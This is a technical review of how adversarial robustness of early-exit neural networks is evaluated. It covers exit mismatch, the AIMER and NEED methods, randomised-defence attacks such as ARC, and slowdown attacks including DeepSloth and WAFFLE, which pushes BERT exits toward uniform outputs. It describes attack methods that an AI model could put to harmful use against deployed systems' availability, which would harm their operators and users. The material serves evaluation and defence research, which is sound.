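Suppose a perturbation fools exits 1 to 6 but not exit 7. PGD returns its last perturbed image regardless, so the evaluation records six wrong labels and one right one. AutoAttack treats the same perturbation as a failure. The usual code then tries the next attack in the set and returns the original image if no attack fools every exit. All seven exits may classify that image correctly, in which case the evaluation records no errors even though the perturbation fooled six exits.

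This rule is particularly unsuitable for testing NEO-KD, which is designed to prevent one perturbation from fooling every exit. Under the rule, a network can score well by keeping one exit correct on each image, even if the attacker can fool whichever exit the network uses. In anytime prediction, a fairer test would attack each exit separately and check only that exit's label. When a threshold determines which exit is used, the attack's success should be judged by the label the network returns.

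Ham and colleagues acknowledge that their adapted attacks are relatively weak because the originals were designed for networks with one output. In Xu and colleagues' results, the stronger of two attacks depended on which exits they targeted. On a ResNet-18 that always used exit 3, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD-100 when both targeted that exit (42.4% against 43.2% accuracy), but much weaker when both targeted the average of all the exits (56.5% against 50.5%).

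The table also lists identical results for NEO-KD under Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, to two decimal places at all seven exits. Two different attacks are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row may be a copy of the other. The 39.35% is therefore not a reliable estimate of robustness under AutoAttack, even with the lenient definition of success.

The PGD-100 figures are more informative. Doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points for both networks, so more steps would probably do little to strengthen PGD on the average loss. But an attack on a specific exit can do more damage. In the transfer experiment, a direct attack on the plain network's first exit left only 18% of the images correctly classified, compared with the 28% robust accuracy that exit appeared to have under the max-average attack. The transfer experiment used only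 images that every exit had classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy over the whole test set would probably be lower still.

### Lessons from ensembles

The idea behind the orthogonal targets comes from ensembles of separate networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues added a training term that makes the networks differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. All the networks can still give the correct class the highest probability, so this diversity need not reduce accuracy. The defence was one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. NEO-KD is less likely to fail completely, because it adds its two terms to adversarial training, but any benefit its diversity shows under one attack may disappear under a better one.

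No later method seems to be designed specifically to reduce transfer between the exits of one network. The closest recent work, *Learning from Peers* (2025), is still about ensembles. It trains each network in an ensemble with its own optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) but with a loss that takes the whole ensemble into account. Among the methods compared, this one gave the lowest success rates for attacks on each network and for attacks transferred from the others. *Learning from Peers* argues that a shared optimizer creates conflicts because a change made for one network can affect all the others.

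An early-exit network cannot avoid this conflict in the same way. Each exit's small classifier can have its own optimizer, but the blocks before it have only one set of weights, which every later exit also uses. Giving each exit separate blocks would remove the conflict, but the network would then have to run a separate set of blocks for every exit it tried.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead combined layers that already responded differently to attacks. With some adversarial training added, combining the layers of one network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 47% to 68%. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* attacked only versions without adversarial training, so it doesn't directly test this result. However, the adversarially trained version used the same rule for combining layers, which masked gradients in those tests, so its 68% may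 also be much too high.

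## Do the robustness figures hold when the attacker targets the exits in use?

Most published robustness figures for early-exit networks come from attacks on one exit, on all exits together, or on whichever exit raises the mean loss most. If the network takes its label from other exits, these attacks can make it look more robust than it is. In 2025, Xu and colleagues measured this error at 13.5 percentage points for a network that always used the same exit, but usually about one point for networks with confidence thresholds. However, their attack ignored the thresholds, so the true error may be larger.

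### Exit mismatch

Exit mismatch occurs when the attacker targets a different set of exits from the one that gives the prediction. A network can take its label from one exit or average the raw scores of several. If the attack covers only some of the exits in use, the others can keep the averaged prediction correct. If it covers extra exits, part of the limited perturbation is used on exits that don't affect the label. If the two sets have no exit in common, the attack works only through the layers they share.

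Xu and colleagues built a four-exit ResNet-18 that always takes its label from exit 3, trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, and attacked each exit in turn with perturbations of up to 8/255. Only the attacked exit differs between rows of the table.

| Exits attacked | Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 75.44 | 80.15 |
| Exit 2 | 65.41 | 74.28 |
| Exit 3 | 43.24 | 42.41 |
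| Exit 4 | 54.12 | 59.34 |
| All exits (average attack) | 50.51 | 56.49 |

Running AutoAttack against the final exit, as one would with an ordinary network, gives a robust accuracy of 59.34%, but the true figure is at most 42.41%.

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD when it targets exit 3 and weaker in every other row. This is probably because it does no more than is needed to fool the targeted exit. FAB, for instance, looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so the image ends up just past that exit's decision boundary. It may still be on the correct side of another exit's boundary, which is slightly different. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, which gives its perturbations a better chance of fooling other exits.

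The same pattern appears outside early-exit networks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that can use either of two scores to recognise adversarial images. When the detector used one score, the system's robust accuracy was 46% under an attack on that score and 64% under an attack on the other.

### Choosing the exits to attack

AIMER (adaptive evaluation of multi-exit robustness) is a method from Xu and colleagues for choosing the attacker's target. It treats the evaluation as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a set of exits to use, and the attacker chooses a set to target with the partial attack. Let $M_{ij}$ be the network's accuracy when the attacker targets set $i$ and the network uses set $j$, and let $s_j$ be the probability that it uses set $j$. The attacker chooses the target that leaves the lowest expected accuracy:

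$$i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_j M_{ij}\, s_j$$

The accuracies form a table called the payoff matrix. In this invented example, each player can choose one of two exits:

| | Network uses exit 1 | Network uses exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on exit 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Attack on exit 2 | 64% | 44% |

Suppose the network uses exit 1 for 70% of images and exit 2 for the rest. An attack on exit 1 leaves an accuracy of $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 60 = 46\%$, and an attack on exit 2 leaves $0.7 \times 64 + 0.3 \times 44 = 58\%$. AIMER therefore attacks exit 1 and reports 46%. The full game would have a third row and a third column for using or attacking both exits together.

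The probabilities $s_j$ depend on how the network chooses its exits. If it always uses the same set, that set has probability 1. If it draws a set at random, the attacker knows the probabilities. For a threshold rule, Xu and colleagues run an average attack on a few batches of images and count how many images stop at each exit.

Measuring the payoff matrix on a whole test set would take too long, so AIMER estimates it from five batches of 128 images. In a check, the estimates were typically within about one percentage point of the accurate values. The estimation took 102 seconds for the four-exit ResNet-18. After that, AIMER needs only one attack per image, whereas max-average needs one for each exit. A complete evaluation with six attack algorithms and five repeats took about 8 hours with AIMER and 30 hours with max-average.

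### The 13.5-point drop and the usual one

The 13.52% figure in the paper's abstract is the difference between two accuracies under AutoAttack for the ResNet-18 that always uses exit 3. Its accuracy was 55.92% with max-average, the strongest of the three earlier attack forms compared, and 42.40% with AIMER.

This comparison understates the best earlier evaluations. Xu and colleagues' single attack targeted only the final exit, but Hu and colleagues had attacked every exit separately and taken the lowest result. That procedure would also have found the right target on this network, because it would have included the attack on exit 3, which leaves 42.41%, almost exactly AIMER's figure. AIMER finds the target faster.

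Networks with confidence thresholds are more typical, and AIMER changes their scores much less. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for six of them. "Earlier" is the lowest score under the final-exit, average and max-average attacks. L2W-DEN is a version of MSDNet that learns how much weight to give each training image, and RANet starts with low-resolution features and moves to higher resolutions only when necessary. The VGG-16 results are for SVHN, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

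| Network | PGD-100, earlier | PGD-100, AIMER | AutoAttack, earlier | AutoAttack, AIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.98 | 35.69 | 39.50 | 38.56 |
| MSDNet | 38.40 | 33.73 | 34.22 | 33.64 |
| Vision transformer | 49.53 | 49.10 | 55.29 | 54.98 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 47.90 | 46.68 | 47.32 | 47.02 |
| L2W-DEN | 44.67 | 41.86 | 63.12 | 62.15 |
| RANet | 43.50 | 42.38 | 43.75 | 43.39 |

Under AutoAttack, AIMER lowers every score by less than a point. Under PGD-100, the drop ranges from 0.3 points for VGG-16 to 4.7 for MSDNet. But a careful evaluator would use both attacks and report the lower score. MSDNet would then fall from 34.22% to 33.64%, and only L2W-DEN (2.8 points) and RANet (1.1) would lose more than a point.

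The error is much larger when max-average is the only attack used. Under PGD-100, MSDNet's accuracy was 43.7% with max-average, ten points higher than with AIMER. The gap was also ten points for L2W-DEN and seven for RANet. The perturbation that max-average keeps may target an exit that few images use. Max-average tends to favour later exits, as in the *NEO-KD* experiments, so its perturbations would often target the wrong exits in a network that stops many images early. Evaluations that use max-average therefore need a second attack as well.

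### What AIMER leaves out

AIMER never attacks the threshold rule. A random choice stands in for the rule, so an image's exit no longer depends on the image. Xu and colleagues list this random choice as a limitation. Suppose that 60% of images stop at exit 2 under the average attack, so AIMER targets exit 2. The new perturbations also change the confidence at every exit, and some of these images may now stop at exit 1 or continue to exit 3. AIMER uses one target for the whole test set, whereas an attacker could run the network on each perturbed image and target a different exit if the first attack failed.

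It also cannot search for the most damaging kind of perturbation, which makes a chosen exit confidently wrong while keeping confidence low at every earlier exit. The AIMER scores for threshold networks are therefore upper limits on their robust accuracy, and nobody has measured how much lower that accuracy would be under an attack on the complete exit rule.

Xu and colleagues also note that the computation needed to estimate the payoff matrix grows exponentially with the number of exits. The matrix has 225 entries for four exits and 16,129 for seven. Most of the time goes to the attacks, but each row needs only one attack, because the same perturbed images can be tested on every set of exits the network might use. At the ResNet-18's speed of about seven seconds per set, a network with seven exits would take about 15 minutes, and a 27-exit network from Hong and colleagues' experiments would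 take nearly 30 years. Someone testing such a network would have to leave out most of the sets, for instance by considering only single exits and groups of neighbouring ones.

If two targets differ by less than a point, an error in the estimated matrix that leads to choosing the wrong one raises the reported accuracy by less than a point. But Xu and colleagues found a few entries where the best attack on one set of exits appeared to be one aimed at a different set. They suspect that the small samples caused this. If they are wrong, an attack aimed at the exits in use is usually, but not always, the strongest.

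### Drawing the exits at random

A defender can also use exit mismatch on purpose. NEED (Nash equilibrium enhanced defence), from the same paper, draws a set of exits at random for each prediction and averages their raw scores. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which exits will be drawn, so some attacks target the wrong exits.

NEED takes its probabilities from the Nash equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, linear programming finds the defender's side of it. With the same payoff matrix as before, the problem is to choose the probabilities $s_j$ that give the highest guaranteed accuracy $v$:

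$$\max_{s,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j M_{ij}\, s_j \ge v \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1, \qquad s_j \ge 0$$

If the network in the two-exit example uses exit 1 with probability $p$ and exit 2 otherwise, an attack on exit 1 leaves an accuracy of $60 - 20p$ percent, and an attack on exit 2 leaves $44 + 20p$ percent. Both equal 52% at $p = 0.4$. Always using the same exit would leave at most 44%, with exit 2, so choosing the exit at random gains eight points without any change to the weights.

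Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, had already used linear programming to choose at random among complete defences with different architectures. The best attack on one defence fooled the others only 22% of the time on average, and mixing them raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by 37.3% over the best single defence. The exits of one network share most of their layers, so a perturbation transfers between them more easily and there is less to gain from mixing them.

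*Aegis* (2023) had already randomised exits to protect against an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights. It draws a few candidate exits at random and stops at the first one that is confident enough, or at the last candidate if none is. Unlike NEED, which ignores confidence, Aegis keeps the threshold rule, so easy images can still stop early.

NEED had the highest robust accuracy of the three networks in the next table. The attack is PGD-20, which uses AIMER to choose the target, and the figures are percentages. The single-output network has the same backbone but no exits.

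| Network and dataset | Single-output network | Always the final exit | Confidence thresholds | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 50.65 | 51.30 | 52.77 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.35 | 42.33 | 42.33 | 45.32 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 43.78 | 49.37 | 49.23 | 50.78 |

Clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet-18, it was 84.4% without exits and 83.6% with NEED. On SVHN, it rose from 89.7% to 93.7%, but always using the final exit already gave 92.4%.

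The largest gain, seven points for the WideResNet, is mostly due to a weak baseline. Larger networks usually gain more from adversarial training, yet without exits the WideResNet scored six points lower than the much smaller ResNet-18. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022), a smaller WideResNet reached 51.88% under PGD at the same limit. Compared with always using the final exit, NEED gained 1.4 points on the WideResNet, 2.1 on the ResNet-18 and 3.0 on the VGG-16.

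Even these smaller gains may come partly from averaging. NEED can combine the scores of several exits, while the other networks in the table use one exit at a time. Comparing NEED with a network that always averages the best fixed set of exits would better show what the random draw adds. The payoff matrix contains the numbers needed to find that set, but the paper doesn't report the result.

### Whether the gain survives a better attack

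NEED's gain depends heavily on the attack. Xu and colleagues combined NEED with four kinds of adversarial training, using a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and FAT stops each training attack soon after the label changes. The EoT-PGD attack averages the gradient over several random draws to account for the defence's randomness. The table gives NEED's lead over the single-output network in percentage points.

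| Training | PGD-100 | EoT-PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.98 |
| TRADES | 0.39 | 0.09 | 5.71 |
| MART | 1.46 | 1.21 | 5.00 |
| FAT | 1.07 | 2.78 | 5.58 |

The gain of up to 5.58% that the abstract gives for NEED is the AutoAttack result with FAT. NEED's gain almost disappears for standard training and TRADES under EoT-PGD, the attack in the table best suited to testing a random defence.

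The AutoAttack figures are the least reliable, because AutoAttack can be much weaker than plain PGD on networks with several outputs. L2W-DEN scored 62% under AutoAttack and 42% under PGD-100, even though AIMER chose the target both times. The VGG-16 with TRADES and NEED also scored higher under AutoAttack (47.8% against 45.9%). Xu and colleagues suspect that the black-box part of AutoAttack transfers poorly to exits it didn't target.

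Randomness also makes AutoAttack less reliable. Square Attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the loss goes up, but if the network answers differently each time, the loss can go up by chance. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence that chose at random among three networks whose gradients were misleading. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for that defence. When AutoAttack detects a random defence, it prints an easily missed warning recommending a version with only gradient attacks, which misleading gradients can defeat. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, does not accept randomised models. NEED's exits come from an adversarially trained network and probably have far better gradients, so its true robustness is unlikely to be that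 far below its score, but its AutoAttack gains are still weak evidence that it is more robust.

Xu and colleagues compared AIMER with averaging over random draws, on an early-exit ResNet-18 with a threshold rule. PGD-20 left 50.93% accuracy with one draw per step and 45.12% with 20 draws. The 20-draw result was almost the same as AIMER's 45.22%, but it took 78 milliseconds per image instead of 4. (The threshold-based ResNet-18 in the comparison with NEED scored six points higher under AIMER, so the two tests apparently used different networks or settings.) The agreement between AIMER and 20-draw averaging is a useful check on AIMER's choice of target, but less so on the final score, because averaging over draws has a known weakness.

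Dbouk and Shanbhag studied that weakness in a 2022 paper. Suppose a defence chooses at random between two classifiers, and the attacker could fool either one by pushing the image in the right direction. If the two directions are very different, pushing the image along their average may fool neither classifier. The defence would then appear to have survived, although an attack on just one classifier would have succeeded half the time.

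Their own attack, ARC, works through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. It adjusts the perturbation to fool each classifier in turn and keeps a change only if the expected accuracy does not rise. They tested it on an earlier defence that chose randomly between two adversarially trained ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy was 61.61% against an attack that maximised the mean loss across the two networks, and 47.43% against ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 51.73%, so the random defence was worse than the network it was supposed to improve on. In a related test, ten random restarts made the mean-loss attack slightly weaker, even though they guarantee a mean loss at least as high, so mean loss was the wrong quantity to maximise.

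Nobody appears to have run ARC on NEED. AIMER avoids part of the problem because it can attack a single exit when that works better than attacking several, but it chooses the same target for all images. Suppose a network uses exit 1 or exit 2 with equal probability. For one image, an attack on exit 1 fools both exits and an attack on exit 2 fools neither. For another image, the reverse is true. Using the same target for both images leaves an accuracy of 50%, while choosing the target separately for each image leaves 0%. Choosing separately requires no more information than AIMER assumes, because the attacker can calculate the expected accuracy on each perturbed image from the known probabilities.

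### When random choice can help at all

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers improves robustness against the best attack on each image. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong. Let $R$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice helps if and only if

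$$R > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When randomizing between the two classifiers helps, the best strategy is to use each with probability one half, and the error under attack is $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - R)$. Otherwise the defender should always use the more robust classifier.

In the two-exit example, the direct attacks leave accuracies of 40% and 44%, so $\eta_1 = 0.60$ and $\eta_2 = 0.56$ if those attacks are as strong as possible. Choosing the exit at random helps only if $R$ is above 4%, and $R$ would have to be 20% to reach the 52% accuracy predicted from the matrix. The matrix can't be used to check whether $R$ is that large, because it records average accuracies and not which images the network misclassifies under each perturbation. The solution to the game also uses exit 1 with a probability of 0.4, which can never be the unique best choice against an attacker who treats each image separately.

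The condition also explains why early exits are hard to use in this defence. The two classifiers need to be about equally robust and to fail under different perturbations. Exits that are close together tend to be equally robust but fail under the same perturbations, while exits that are far apart do so less often but may differ more in accuracy. The theorem covers only choices that do not depend on the image, so it applies to NEED but not to a threshold rule.

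### Keeping the draw secret

NEED's protection also depends on the attacker not seeing which exit is drawn before making the perturbation. With the probabilities from the example, an attacker who saw the draw would always attack the exit in use and reduce accuracy to $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 44 = 42.4\%$, which is lower than if the network had always used exit 2. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares games where the attacker sees the defender's choice with games where the attacker does not. Seeing the choice never makes the attacker worse off in its setting, where a defender whose choice is visible cannot randomise.

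Running time can reveal which exit was drawn, because deeper exits take longer. In tests on six-exit versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, *Weaponizing the Exit* identified the exit from the running time alone with more than 99% accuracy. If each draw is independent, knowing the last one doesn't help an attacker predict the next. But the attacker could still use running times to estimate the probability of each exit, and could exploit a device that kept one draw for a whole session.

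An attacker who can send the same image repeatedly doesn't need to know the draw. If a perturbation fools the network on 30% of draws, the chance of at least one wrong label in five attempts is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure when the attacker has one attempt, as with a road sign seen by a passing car, but it overstates the robustness of an upload filter that allows repeated attempts.

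### Computation with NEED

Xu and colleagues don't report how much computation NEED uses at inference. Their table of computational requirements gives the time needed to evaluate a network, so it doesn't show whether NEED saves any computation compared with the backbone.

A rough calculation suggests that any saving would be small. A set of exits costs as much as its deepest member, and with four exits, 8 of the 15 possible sets contain the final one. If the exits were evenly spaced and every set equally likely, the average cost would be

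$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.25}{15} = 0.82$$

of the full computation. The equilibrium probabilities could give a higher or lower figure. They depend only on accuracy, so nothing in the method favours cheap sets. One could add the cost of each set to the payoff and look for a balance between accuracy and computation, but the paper does not try this.

NEED is also not dynamic inference in the usual sense, because the amount of computation depends on the draw and not on the image. A perturbation therefore can't make the network run longer, but an easy image is as likely to run through every layer as a difficult one, which defeats the purpose of an exit rule. NEED's robust accuracy and the savings of a threshold network thus come from different systems.

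### What an adequate evaluation would include

The attack has to account for how the network chooses its exits. For each image, the evaluator should try several targets and keep any perturbation that succeeds against the network as it actually runs.

| How the network chooses | What to attack | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event ends the computation | Each exit separately | By the label at that exit |
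| Confidence thresholds | Each exit in turn, making it confidently wrong while earlier exits stay unsure | By the label the network returns |
| Random draw | Single exits and sets of exits, separately for each image | By the probability of a wrong label over all draws |

The evaluator can compute the score for a random draw exactly. One full pass through a four-exit network gives the outputs of all four exits, and averaging the outputs within each of the 15 possible sets of exits gives that set's label. The evaluator can then add up the probabilities of the sets that give the wrong label. ARC could use the same calculation to decide which changes to keep.

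*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences with a varied set of attacks, adapting the attacks to the defence, and showing that they have converged. For an early-exit network, this means running PGD with more steps until accuracy stops falling, and adding a version of AutoAttack that measures success by the label the network returns. If accuracy is then higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, the adaptation of AutoAttack is faulty.

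Attack code needs checking as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that an error in its first attack produced perturbations that were too large. After that, the final images were saved to disk and tested against the original defence with a separate program. The same precaution would suit early-exit networks, where an evaluator may replace the exit rule with a smooth substitute during the attack and must restore it for the final score.

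The comparison needs a well-trained single-output network under an equally thorough attack, and several training runs of both networks. Xu and colleagues repeated each test five times, which measures variation from the attack and the random draw but not variation between training runs. That variation could account for a gain of one or two points over a separately trained backbone.

No study up to December 2026 appears to have re-tested AIMER or NEED. More recent work on attacks against early exits is mostly about privacy, as in *Weaponizing the Exit*, or running time, which *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys. Robustness evaluations should also cover running time by reporting average FLOPs on both clean and attacked images.

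## Can an attacker take away the savings?

An attacker who can perturb each image separately can take away nearly all the computation that early exits save. Hong and colleagues showed this on four early-exit networks with DeepSloth, an attack that keeps confidence at every early exit too low for the network to stop. Adversarial training protects part of the saving, but it also makes the network slower on clean images. The slowdown from an attack is limited because the network can run each layer and exit only once per image.

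### Keeping every exit unsure

Attacks on the label often make an early-exit network faster, since an exit that is confidently wrong still ends the computation. DeepSloth therefore aims for low confidence instead of a wrong label. It searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that brings the output of every early exit as close as possible to $u$, which gives all classes the same probability:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \mathrm{CE}(u, f_i(x+\delta))$$

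The search is standard PGD with 30 steps. A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so the attack works against both kinds of threshold. The formula contains no thresholds, so it avoids the step function that masks gradients in attacks on the exit rule. The sum leaves out the final exit, which returns a label regardless of its confidence.

### What DeepSloth did to four networks

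The networks were an MSDNet with six exits, a VGG-16 and a MobileNet with 14 each, and a ResNet-56 with 27. Hong and colleagues set the thresholds to save as much computation as possible while keeping accuracy within 5% of each network's best. The perturbation limit was about 8/255.

They measured the saving by its efficacy. For each fraction of the full computation, they plotted the share of images that had already stopped, and took the area under the curve. If one draws the curve in steps, this area is exactly

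$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}{C_N}$$

where $C_N$ is the cost of running the whole network. Hong and colleagues estimated the area with straight lines between the points, so the match is only approximate, but an efficacy of 0.77 means that the network saves roughly 77% of its computation.

| Network | Dataset | No attack | DeepSloth | One perturbation per class | One perturbation for all images |
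|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
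| ResNet-56 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

DeepSloth removed 90 to 100% of the efficacy in every case. On CIFAR-10, it raised the VGG-16's average computation from about 23% of the full network's to 99%.

Accuracy also fell, to 13% for that network, because a wrong class can easily score highest when the output is nearly flat. But an attacker can keep the output nearly flat and still choose which class scores highest. An output of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the other nine gives the right answer and is still far below any useful threshold. When Hong and colleagues made the correct class slightly more likely in the target output, the VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02. An operator who checks only accuracy could easily miss this attack.

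### What the attack costs the attacker

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward one. Thirty steps therefore take about as much computation as 90 predictions, but they make the victim waste less than one prediction's worth. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the attack unattractive.

A reusable perturbation avoids the problem. The attacker computes it once, in about two seconds from 250 training images, and adds it to any image. The slowdown is much smaller, as the last column of the table shows. The VGG-16's average computation on CIFAR-10 rose from about 23% to 38%. With looser thresholds, the attack had almost no effect, reducing efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.86, but those thresholds also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 88% to 79%.

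Attackers who can't see the network's weights did about as well as those with a reusable perturbation. They computed DeepSloth perturbations on a substitute network and used them on the target. Perturbations made on an MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, and so did perturbations made on a VGG-16 trained for a different task, CIFAR-100. Perturbations made on the VGG-16 lowered the MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87.

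### Splitting a network between a device and a server

The attack is more effective when a slow connection separates two parts of the network. Hong and colleagues placed the MSDNet's layers up to the first exit on a small device and the rest on a cloud server, with a round trip of about 11 milliseconds between them. The device sends an image to the server only if the first exit's prediction has low confidence.

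| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images sent to the server | 5% | 67% |
| Average transmission delay, clean | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Attacked images sent to the server | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average transmission delay, attacked | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack increases latency by 1.5 to 5 times, but the increase in these averages is 1.5 times for Tiny ImageNet and about 20 times for CIFAR-10. In the main text, the range is the ratio of the victim's added delay to the two milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, which is about 5 for CIFAR-10. The averages also leave out the time to run the network, about 10 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet, so the total response time rises by a smaller factor.

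### What adversarial training protects

Hong and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks. They trained a VGG-16 backbone on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, added exits, and trained the exits on different kinds of perturbed images. Clean accuracy was 72 or 73% for all of these networks, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

| Perturbed images used to train the exits | Efficacy, clean | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, average attack |
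|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.77 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Standard PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Average attack | 0.53 | 0.32 | 35% |
| Max-average attack | 0.57 | 0.32 | 30% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 14% |
| DeepSloth and standard PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 23% |

Training against label attacks therefore helps against slowdowns. A network trained with standard PGD still saved about a third of its computation under DeepSloth, and its accuracy was 70%. But it also saved less on clean images. If a share $p$ of all images is attacked, its average efficacy exceeds that of the ordinary network when

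$$0.61(1-p) + 0.33p > 0.77(1-p) + 0.01p$$

which requires $p$ to be above one third. An operator who expects fewer attacks than that would spend more computation with the adversarially trained network, and would have to justify it by its more robust labels.

An exit can keep the right label under attack but lose the confidence required to stop early. If it gives the correct class a probability above 0.5, which means a cross-entropy loss below 0.69, it always returns the right label. Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 requires a loss below 0.11. If training could keep the loss at or below 0.5 for every allowed perturbation, the correct class would always have a probability of at least 0.61. No attack could then change the label, but an attacker might still be able to stop every image from exiting early.

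Training on label attacks also exposes the network to few inputs that cause slowdowns. A confident mistake that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while a uniform output over ten classes has a loss of 2.3. PGD searches for the highest loss, so it tends to produce confident mistakes.

Training on DeepSloth images made the exits more confident and recovered most of the saving on clean images, but accuracy under the average attack fell to 14%. Training against label attacks favours unsure outputs on images that a small perturbation could move into another class, which conflicts with making the exits confident. Training on both kinds of perturbation gave the same efficacy as training on standard PGD alone, so the DeepSloth images added no protection. These results come from one backbone and one way of mixing the images, and a different balance might do better.

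### Skipped layers and text

Slowdown attacks also work on networks that skip layers. One of the first was ILFO, which Haque, Chauhan and colleagues published in 2020. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes its objective as the size of the perturbation plus the distance between the network's current state and one in which every layer is active. According to Pan and colleagues, ILFO restored 81% of the skipped computation on ImageNet for SkipNet, which skips whole blocks, and 91% for SACT, which can stop early in parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 84% and 73%. ILFO restored only 5% on a CIFAR-10 SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning, but Pan and colleagues' own attack was stronger than ILFO on every network they tested.

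Early-exit networks and layer-skipping networks share some of the weakness. DeepSloth images made for an MSDNet, which has early exits, reduced the saving of a SkipNet, which has none, from about 50% to 32%.

For text, *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* introduces WAFFLE. It adapts TextFooler, an attack that replaces words to change the predicted label, so that the replacements instead bring the exits' outputs close to uniform. In one example, changing "He" to "Her" made a sentence go past all 11 early exits without stopping. The table gives efficacy on three language tasks for DeeBERT, which stops when a single exit is confident enough, and for the patience rule, which waits for several exits to agree.

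| Exit rule | Task | No attack | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | QNLI | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DeeBERT | MRPC | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| DeeBERT | CoLA | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Patience | QNLI | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Patience | MRPC | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Patience | CoLA | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

On QNLI and MRPC, TextFooler slowed the patience model much more than DeeBERT. A likely reason is that changing the label at only some exits breaks the agreement that patience requires. The two also use different base models (BERT and ALBERT), so the exit rule may not explain all of the gap. SAME, another 2023 attack on language models, targets this agreement directly by pushing each exit towards a different label from the one before, according to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues. Although the patience rule resists label attacks better, its running time is easier to disturb.

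Adversarial training did not solve the problem for text either, because the defended models saved less computation or lost a lot of accuracy. Asking ChatGPT to clean up the text before classification removed WAFFLE's changes, but a chatbot uses far more computation than BERT, so this defence uses more than the exits could save.

### The most a slowdown can cost

At worst, an attack makes an early-exit network run all its layers once, which removes the saving but adds almost no computation beyond the backbone's. For Hu and colleagues' ResNet-38, this worst case took only 2% more computation than the backbone. Programs that generate text have no such limit, since each extra word takes more computation. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues cite an attack that made Microsoft's translation service respond 6,000 times more slowly.

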